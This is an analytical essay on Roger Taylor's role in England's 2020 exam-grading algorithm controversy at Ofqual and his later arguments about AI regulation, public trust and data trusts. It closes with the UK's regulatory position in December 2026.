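Scotland abandoned its moderated grades shortly before the English results came out. The same day, Williamson decided to let pupils in England appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual advised that this was very risky, because few pupils had sat a full set of mocks under exam conditions.

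Pupils received their A-level results on Thursday 13 August. At about 3pm on the Saturday, Ofqual published rules for the mock appeals. Taylor said Ofqual had agreed the rules with Williamson's office. Under them, a school could not use a mock to claim a higher grade than the one its head had already signed off as the most likely. That evening Williamson phoned the chief regulator and then Taylor, and asked for the board to reconsider the rules. The board met at about 10pm and took them down. By then, Taylor said, it looked as though 85–90% of candidates would get their teachers' grade anyway, while a few would miss out because they had no suitable mock.

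On Sunday evening Ofqual decided to use the teachers' grades for everyone, and the government announced the change on Monday. *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that pupils kept the calculated grade if it was higher than their teachers' grade. The exam board Pearson then withdrew its results for BTECs (vocational qualifications) the night before they were due, to make them consistent with the change. Prospect reported that some universities had too many students and asked applicants to defer or change subject.

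### "Humans, not machines"

The prime minister blamed a "mutant algorithm". Taylor rejected this in *Is the algorithm working for us?* (2021), an essay for the Centre for Progressive Policy, a think tank. "The mistakes were made by humans, not machines," he wrote (quoted in The Independent, 2021). He argued that the algorithm was unbiased and did what it was asked to do, but that the request was unfair. In the think tank's press release, *Ex head of Ofqual argues failure to learn lessons of 2020 algorithm* (2021), he said that the decision-makers had given too little weight to what students justifiably saw as fair, and too much to letting the administration of education carry on as normal.

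He had given the MPs the example of 1,000 pupils who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them have a bad day and miss it. Without exams, a regulator that wants to keep the total at 800 has to choose 200 pupils to disappoint, although each can reasonably say they were an A-grade student.

The result is worse than Taylor suggested. If nothing distinguishes the pupils, about 160 of the 200 who are refused an A would have earned it, and about 160 of the 800 who receive one would not, making 320 wrong grades. Giving everybody an A produces only 200 wrong grades, all in the pupils' favour. Good rankings would reduce the 320, but a model can match the national total exactly and still misgrade more pupils than a generous teacher would.

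This complicates Taylor's main argument about accuracy and legitimacy. Kernohan (2021), in *Legitimacy and Ofqual*, quotes his claim that it can be "rational to prefer a legitimate but relatively inaccurate system" to a more accurate one that people do not accept. People do accept exams. Taylor also thought the public was as angry about what the algorithm got right as about its errors. The school a pupil attends does help to predict their grades, but people object when a formula uses this against them. He told the MPs that the process felt unfair because pupils had lacked "the appropriate degree of agency", which is what he had wanted the CDEI to give people. All this is persuasive, but the pupils who protested were not choosing legitimacy over accuracy, since many had good reason to think their grade was wrong.

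Taylor thought the government should have accepted higher grades and paid for more university places. According to The National, he wrote that it had been "hopelessly naive" to allocate places on the basis of an estimate. The government ended up with higher grades and more places anyway, but without a plan. The next year's applicants bore some of the consequences. In *The Interview*, her profile of Taylor for FE Week, Staufenberg (2021) noted that teachers were reporting pupils with top grades and no offers, because universities had taken too many students in 2020.

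### The leaving certificate

In a footnote, Taylor outlined an alternative that did not need an algorithm. Schools would have sent their teachers' grades to pupils and to UCAS, the university admissions service. Ofqual would have issued a school leaving certificate without claiming it was equivalent to A levels. Universities would have cancelled their existing offers and made new ones using the teachers' grades.

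Kernohan pointed out that every applicant would have lost their offer and entered what amounted to clearing, the late-summer process for filling vacant university places. He also saw no reason why the public should find university admissions especially legitimate. Taylor conceded that it was "something of a stretch" to think people would have accepted the plan. It would have described the grades more honestly, but some teachers would still have been more generous than others, and admissions staff would have had to deal with that in a few weeks.

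Accounts also differ on whether Ofqual ever recommended grading by algorithm. Taylor's essay says that Ofqual put forward two options, socially distanced exams and leaving certificates, and that the government rejected both. In *An A\*, in Reputation Management?* (2021), Dennis Sherwood, who writes about the reliability of exam grades, checked this against Ofqual's options paper of 16 March 2020. He found that the paper considered 11 options and shortlisted three. One was to adjust teachers' estimates statistically to match previous years, which is close to what happened. The leaving certificate was among the eight that Ofqual discarded.

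Ofqual may have returned to the idea later, since Kernohan describes it as under consideration that summer. The March paper also confirms that Ofqual preferred exams, and Ofqual warned ministers at the time that it might be impossible to moderate estimates fairly for every pupil. But judging by that paper, Ofqual was less opposed to an algorithm at the start than the essay suggests.

### Would another model have worked?

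Taylor told Staufenberg that Ofqual had faced "an unsolvable problem". His best evidence is Scotland, where the model gave more weight to teachers' grades but the public still rejected the results. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Securing public confidence in algorithms* (2021) found that the four UK nations had used different models, none of which won public confidence.

The statistics regulator was more hopeful. It thought statistical models could win public confidence if their developers were open about the limitations, tested whether the people affected would accept them, and set out clear grounds for appeal. The 2020 results do not settle whether this is possible, because all four nations were trying to replace cancelled exams. The results show only that people would not accept a prediction in place of an exam, while Taylor told Staufenberg more broadly that people will not let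 "predictive algorithms" drive decisions about their lives.

Sherwood questioned the reliability of the exams themselves in *School exams don't have to be fair* (2020), citing an admission by Glenys Stacey, Ofqual's acting chief regulator, that ordinary grades are "reliable to one grade either way". He puts their reliability at 75%, meaning that about one grade in four would change if a senior examiner marked the work again. *How reliable are exam grades?*, published by the Higher Education Policy Institute, calls it a gross misrepresentation to say that one grade in four is therefore wrong, because expert examiners can legitimately give the same essay slightly different marks.

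Either way, the point supports Taylor. People tolerate a good deal of error in exams. Ofqual was reassured that its model was about as accurate as ordinary marking, but the two figures measure different things. Examiners disagree about work that the pupil has done. The model's errors concerned exams that nobody had sat, so a pupil had no exam answers to cite in an appeal.

The essay was more positive about algorithms in recruitment. Taylor argued that they were helping employers make more nuanced decisions and hire a more diverse group of people into elite jobs, and that qualifications would have to adapt. He told Staufenberg that every student should have a digital record of their achievements, so that less would depend on a single grade. His optimism about recruitment algorithms is in some tension with his view that people reject predictive algorithms, although a system that assesses what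 applicants can do at least gives them the agency that pupils lacked in 2020. But some of the evidence for better hiring comes from employers describing their own tests, and the CDEI's bias review had found that recruiters had no British standard to check such tools against.

### Secrecy, gaming and ministers

In July 2020 the Education Committee told Ofqual to publish the model immediately. Ofqual had already described the general approach, but it withheld the formulas and the definition of a small class until results day. Taylor said this was because teachers who knew the details could have gamed the system by adjusting the grades they submitted. He also said that once the grades were in, full publication would have let some pupils work out their results early.

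The first reason no longer applied once schools had submitted their grades in June. The second was a reason not to show everyone the formulas, but Ofqual could still have shown them to independent statisticians in confidence. The Royal Statistical Society had offered help and, according to Halfon, found Ofqual's conditions too strict to accept. Taylor later published the non-disclosure agreement. When Staufenberg told him that experts are not "everyone", he answered that no model would have worked. If so, outside experts might have helped Ofqual find that out sooner. Huy Duong, who had been warning Ofqual since April, used a single slide from its July symposium to estimate that the model would lower nearly 40% of A-level grades. The Guardian reported his estimate six days before the results.

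Taylor also cited broad support for the plan. In Ofqual's consultation, 54% agreed with the weight it proposed to give schools' past results and 33% disagreed. Sherwood replied that this consensus meant little, because nobody outside Ofqual knew what the algorithm would do. He had originally supported moderation, assuming it would be a check on unusual schools and not a way of setting each pupil's grade. Sherwood's objection is strong and fits the definition of transparency in Taylor's own 2016 book.

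Ofqual did not drop the model after the committee's warning because its board believed that an elected government was better placed than a regulator to decide what the public would accept. "Politics is for politicians," Taylor told Staufenberg. This is a respectable principle, and Ofqual had repeatedly told ministers about the risks, including in a briefing for Downing Street on 7 August. But Parliament had given Ofqual a legal duty to maintain public confidence in grades, and Taylor told the MPs that Ofqual could refuse a direction that contradicted its duties. Ofqual eventually made the decision to use teachers' grades itself instead of leaving it to Williamson.

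### Two chairs

Taylor's dual role at Ofqual and the CDEI drew criticism as soon as the grading failed. Byline Times' *Exams Watchdog Boss Flouted Concerns on Algorithm Bias* (2020) accused him of ignoring the warnings about biased data in the CDEI's own 2019 interim report. That goes too far, since Ofqual tested its model for differences between groups, though it was wrong to treat those tests as enough. Anna Thomas, director of the Institute for the Future of Work and an independent member of the bias review's steering group, raised a more serious problem in *Algorithms and Equality* (2020). She listed Taylor's dual role among the "obvious obstacles or conflicts" that closer work between government departments would have exposed.

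Taylor chaired both the CDEI, which advised the government on algorithms, and Ofqual, which was responsible for the most controversial algorithm in the country. Thomas and Freeguard both drew attention to this, but neither describes any steps the CDEI took to manage it, and it remains unclear whether Taylor stood aside from its discussions of the exam grades. He stayed on as CDEI chair, and he and the rest of the board signed the preface to the bias review three months after the reversal. Even if he had stood aside, the CDEI would have struggled to look impartial about Ofqual. The Office for Statistics Regulation, not the CDEI, reviewed the exam models in detail.

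Taylor left Ofqual at the end of 2020. He told Staufenberg that 2021 would be difficult and that having "the same grey, old bloke in place" would not help the regulator.

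## His case on AI regulation, public trust and control of data, 2021 to 2026

Taylor's term at the CDEI ended six months after he left Ofqual. In a farewell article on 30 June 2021, he praised the centre's reports and its practical work with the police, recruiters and the Cabinet Office. But he thought the UK had lost ground since 2019, when it set out to lead the world's debate on managing AI. The pandemic, Brexit and a change of government had taken up ministers' attention. Meanwhile, support for general AI laws and new AI regulators was growing, led by the EU, and he considered this the wrong model.

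### Sector regulators and a central expert body

Taylor still favoured the model he had described to MPs in 2019, in which sector regulators lead and a central expert body supports and coordinates them. He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that self-driving cars raise different problems from social media feeds or diagnostic software. But he now accepted that the model's supporters had to do much more to show that it worked. It would need safe ways to share data, standards for auditing, competent sector regulators and internationally agreed norms.

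Much of the article was about putting this into practice. "The delivery is the policy," he told the incoming board, because a policy of encouraging data trusts, for example, is worth little until somebody runs one. He complained that one department led on moving personal data between companies, another on data intermediaries, and the Government Digital Service on digital identity, with little connecting the three. He preferred Singapore's approach, in which the government chooses priority industries and organises rules, data, purchasing and grants around them.

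The next year, in *New approaches to data stewardship in education*, Taylor (2022) added the practical argument that overseeing the fairness of data-driven decisions in health, education, finance and the rest of life was an "unfeasibly large" task for one regulator. Other laws already covered many of the issues. He thought the EU's proposed AI law recognised this, because it required organisations using AI to show they had a system for managing its risks.

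That is a more favourable view of the EU's plan than he took in 2021, and it separates the question of a single AI law from that of a single regulator, which he had combined in the farewell article. A country can pass a general law and leave existing regulators to enforce most of it. Taylor's argument about scale is a good one against a single regulator but gives little reason to oppose a single law.

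He also discussed regulation on an Accenture podcast in September 2022 with Ali Shah, who led the consultancy's work on responsible AI. Accenture (2022) presented regulation as a problem for senior executives, who had to plan for rules that would vary with each country's values. Taylor was an adviser to Accenture, which had a commercial interest in companies wanting help with AI rules. He already preferred sector regulators before he took this role.

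### Why he compares AI with medicines

Taylor wrote in the farewell article that "AI is like a drug, not like a bicycle." People can find out whether a bicycle works by riding it, but someone who takes a pill and feels better can't tell whether the pill was responsible, and it may be dangerous to find out by trying. Medicines regulators therefore set standards for the evidence manufacturers must produce. In the 2022 essay he also argued that people can safely choose a car for its shape or an airline for its food because regulation has made a disastrous choice unlikely.

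Software that schools buy to detect cheating shows why AI belongs in the same category as the pill. If the software wrongly accuses 4% of native English speakers and 8% of pupils who learned English later, a school with 25 pupils in each group would expect one false accusation among the native speakers and two among the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. Across 100 such schools, the expected numbers are 100 and 200, which makes obvious a bias that no single school could detect, however careful its teachers.

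Taylor concluded that governance helps innovation. Without agreed standards of evidence, buyers cannot tell a good product from "snake oil", and cautious ones avoid both. He wanted ministers planning rules against online harms to think equally about "online goods". Companies were using recommendation systems mainly to sell things, but the same technology could help people look after their health, find a new career or plan for retirement. Lord Holmes, a peer who wants an AI law, has also called a choice between innovation and regulation "complete nonsense" (Hogg, 2025, *'Complete nonsense' to choose between AI innovation and regulation*). The argument that governance helps innovation can support either side of the debate about a general AI law.

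Taylor acknowledged two weaknesses in the comparison. The dangers of a data-driven system are hard to predict, and nobody had expected recommendation systems to help spread misinformation on such a scale. AI is also not one class of product, since it changes many products and brings new risks to each. Another difference matters more for his position. Medicines regulation works because a company cannot legally sell a drug until a regulator has accepted the evidence. Taylor borrowed the standards of evidence but did not propose a licence, and voluntary standards would still let companies sell AI products that had never met them.

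### The 8% and the surveys

One of Taylor's four pieces of advice to the new board was headed "Make people happy". He wrote that the CDEI's pandemic surveys had found that most people favoured the government using data to address their concerns. But only 8% believed that its use of data about them brought them any direct benefit. He thought this was the main reason for what the CDEI called "tenuous trust", in which people are willing to let the government use data until somebody raises a concern.

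Taylor put this down partly to the government's choice of projects. Officials tend to apply data to the problems they find most pressing, such as predicting crime or identifying children at risk, which are also among the most contentious. He did not object to this in principle, but he doubted that using AI in high-stakes decisions would ever build trust. He wanted the government to put more effort into helping people with everyday tasks, such as finding a job or training course, managing a pension or navigating government information. Online car tax and the vaccination record in the NHS app showed that the public sector could run such services well.

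The 8% figure does not appear in the CDEI's *Reflecting on the use of AI and data-driven technology in the pandemic* (2021), which summarises the surveys, so it is difficult to check and the wording of the question is unclear. The summary reports that 42% of people thought digital technology was improving the UK's situation in the pandemic, while 7% thought it was making things worse. These results need not contradict Taylor's figure, because people can believe that technology helps the country without noticing any benefit to themselves.

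According to the CDEI's *COVID-19 Repository & Public Attitudes*, the polling company Deltapoll surveyed 12,113 people online in six surveys between June and December 2020. Of these, 43% trusted that the right rules were in place for digital technology in the pandemic, and 24% did not. When asked for the main reason the technology might not work well, 39% doubted that people and organisations would use it properly, while 17% pointed to the technology itself. Trust in the rules predicted whether someone thought digital technology had a role in the pandemic better than age, education, worry about the virus or belief that the technology would be effective.

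Taylor cited the CDEI's surveys as showing that "belief in effective regulation is key to public trust". They support a weaker claim, because people who are trusting in general may answer favourably about both regulation and trust, and the surveys did not test whether better rules would change anyone's mind.

*Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) reports an online survey of nearly 5,000 adults, carried out for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July and August 2024. It found that 85% trusted the NHS to act in their best interest and 67% trusted regulators, but only 38% trusted the government, up from 31% a year earlier. The gap between the NHS and the government fits Taylor's theory, since most people have benefited directly from the NHS. But people's willingness to share data depended mainly on which organisations were involved, and less on how they would use the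 data or what safeguards they had. That is awkward for Taylor, who had hoped to build trust through better uses and safeguards, though he could still be right over the long run if organisations earn their reputations that way.

The NHS app is the kind of everyday service he had in mind, and 74% of adults had it or an equivalent by May 2026, according to Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*. But DSIT's survey found that the share of people who trusted the NHS to use data effectively to improve its services had fallen from 78% to 73% in a year. A leak of patient data shortly before the survey may explain some of the fall, and convenient services may do little for trust in an organisation that loses people's records.

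Surveys about AI show a similar lack of confidence in government. In August 2025 the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2025) found that 41% of adults in Great Britain thought AI would benefit them. Only 29% trusted the government to use AI for some of its tasks, and 43% did not. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports a survey for the innovation charity Nesta, in which 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly and 41% thought AI was dangerous and should not be used there at all. None of these surveys repeated the question about direct benefit from government data, so they cannot show whether the 8% has risen.

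Taylor's advice is a sensible guide to what the government should build next, but it doesn't help much with the contentious systems that already exist. For example, a popular pensions service would not make a council's child-protection algorithm any more accurate.

### Who should control the data

Taylor's most radical proposal concerns who holds data. In the 2022 essay, he traced the harms of the digital economy to cases where one organisation has exclusive control of data about people but different interests from theirs. Data protection law requires a company to have a legal basis and a legitimate purpose for using data. Taylor thought the more serious danger was that a company would use data for a purpose people approve of, but in a way that harms them.

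His example was Google Classroom. Google gives schools free software for email and homework, and says it uses the data only to monitor and improve its services. New Mexico sued the company, claiming it had illegally tracked children under 13. Google settled without admitting it had broken the law, and agreed to do more to police age checks in its app store and to fund an education initiative in the state. Taylor thought the settlement had changed nothing significant for children. "Improving services" might mean a better layout for emails, or it might mean building an AI that reads pupils' essays, notes how late they do their homework and advises teachers based on these profiles. Such an AI could be very good or very bad for pupils, and a parent asked for consent cannot know which.

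He wanted to separate control of data from the business of selling apps. In a school, it might work like this:

1. Each pupil has a personal data store holding a defined set of information, including the school's records.
2. The school runs a data trust on standard terms with pupils or their parents. An independent body of trustees might operate a group of these trusts for similar schools.
3. A software company applies to the trust for access. The terms cover what it may do with the data and how it must assess the effects on pupils.
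4. The company returns the data its product generates, such as activities and test scores, to the trust.
5. Any assessment of bias or benefit uses the trust's data instead of the company's own.

The law would bar the organisations controlling the data from selling apps, so they would have no product to protect. A group of 100 schools could also detect bias that no single school could see. Taylor had proposed a similar separation in his Melbourne lecture.

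Taylor wrote that this mechanism "replaces regulation with market incentives", which is only partly true, because he also wanted a legal authority with a budget, target dates and duties to report on progress. The EU's Data Governance Act had set up a framework for sharing data, and the UK was exploring something similar. But he argued that permitting data trusts would not be enough, because the market failure that makes them necessary also stops them from appearing. He accepted that nobody could design the whole system in advance, and suggested starting in education with something small and useful, such as digital certificates for qualifications.

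Trustees might not be able to stand up to the companies. Taylor wanted the trust to be the "equal" of a firm like Google in its ability to control and understand data, which would take expertise that few schools can afford. He pointed to working examples of parts of his design, including Open Banking, which lets customers move their financial data, and Skywise, through which companies in the aircraft industry share data. Those industries have more money and technical staff than a group of school trustees would have. The trustees might also hesitate to cut off software that teachers relied on every day.

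Taylor has continued this work at King's College London, where he is an honorary professor. His King's profile lists among his interests new ways of controlling data that allow "contestability", meaning that people can challenge claims about the impact and benefits of an AI system. Such a challenge requires someone outside the company to have the evidence, which is how his 2016 book defined transparency. He is Impact Lead at the Centre for Data Futures, which King's describes as studying how people can take part in data-based tools over the long term, from data collection to interface design.

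For 2025–26 he and Mark Coté, who leads the project, received a fellowship to plan a Centre for Data Sharing. According to King's College London's *Institute Fellows 2025-26*, they aim to develop a British model for sharing personal data that gives people more agency, strengthens consent and stays close to the EU's approach. They also plan to work out what the law would require. The university published this description in 2025, so it covers only the project's aims. The emphasis on consent can be reconciled with his earlier criticism of individual consent as a "pretence" of control, because agreeing once to join a body that negotiates for its members is different from clicking "accept" on every app.

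### The case for a general law

The most thorough British argument against Taylor's position came from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, in September 2026. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), followed ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. The committee found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators responsible for some of AI's harms and no single body to coordinate them. People often do not know that an organisation has used AI on them, cannot see why it produced a given result, and may find that no regulator can put things right. Developers can pass legal liability on to their customers, who are often less able to find or prevent a fault. The committee wanted an AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and risk-based obligations for the rest.

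Sector regulation starts with the organisation using AI, so it is weakest when the fault lies with a supplier to every sector. Suppose a bank, a recruitment agency and a council all use the same language model, which tends to rate people with foreign names slightly lower. The financial regulator can act against the bank, but the recruitment agency has no such regulator, and the council may not have told anyone that it uses the model. None of the three knows how the developer trained it, and the developer may be in California. Taylor had argued that AI needs regulation suited to each context because it is a general-purpose technology. For the same reason, somebody also has to be responsible for what those contexts have in common.

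His central expert body could fill this gap only if it had the power to demand information from developers, which the CDEI never had. His model also depends on competent sector regulators. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* called the approach adaptable and grounded in context, but noted that many regulators lack resources, powers and technical expertise.

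Taylor has also had support in Parliament. The House of Commons science committee said in 2024 that the sectoral approach was right, according to WiredGov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. A House of Lords inquiry into language models proposed a design similar to his, but with stronger powers. It called for central support teams, common auditing methods, and powers for some regulators to investigate and impose sanctions, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*.

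A new AI regulator would still need doctors to judge diagnostic software and financial experts to judge credit scores, so it would have to duplicate existing regulators or rely on them. Taylor's case holds up well on that point. The human rights committee has the better argument about duties and powers, because good coordination cannot make a developer liable or give a rejected job applicant somewhere to complain.

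### The position in December 2026

The UK has kept the sector regulators but not the independent central body. During the pandemic the CDEI described itself as an independent expert committee led by a board of specialists. By the time of its first tracker survey, UKAuthority's *Survey shows mixed public views on attitudes to use of data* described it as working within the culture department. By 2024 it had become the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, part of DSIT, which now runs the tracker. It never received the statutory footing that Taylor had supported. His call for auditing standards has had more success. The government has published the Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap, a plan for independent checks on AI products. techUK's *Unpacking the Digital Ethics Summit 2025* (2025) lists the roadmap among the year's main developments.

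The EU instead adopted a general law, the AI Act, in 2024. In 2025 it began to apply the Act's bans on certain uses and its rules for developers of general-purpose models. The Act places heavier duties on riskier uses, and Heaton (2026), in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*, observed that the human rights committee's proposal does the same. National authorities do much of the enforcement, so the Act did not need the single all-purpose regulator that Taylor considered unworkable.

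British ministers have said since 2024 that they intend to legislate for the most powerful models, but Heaton noted in September 2026 that they had not introduced a bill. That month a government spokesperson, quoted in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), said nobody should assume existing rules "will always be sufficient". In October ministers proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026).

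In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's powers over AI. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) pointed out that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The state had no general power to see a model before release, require incident reports or stop a dangerous system from being deployed. The committee wanted new legislation, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

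The government decided to seek international agreement first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue common standards. Four days later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and said that testing before release should not become a legal duty. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that he feared companies would respond by withholding their best models from Britain. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in the country. Reynolds's worry is a serious objection to rules on foreign developers, but a much weaker one to rules on how British employers,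 police forces and councils use AI, the area in which Taylor did most of his work.

Taylor did not discuss catastrophic risk from advanced AI in his farewell article or the 2022 essay, and his King's profile does not list it among his interests. His decision to keep the CDEI away from very long-term questions was about the centre's priorities and does not show what he thinks of the danger.
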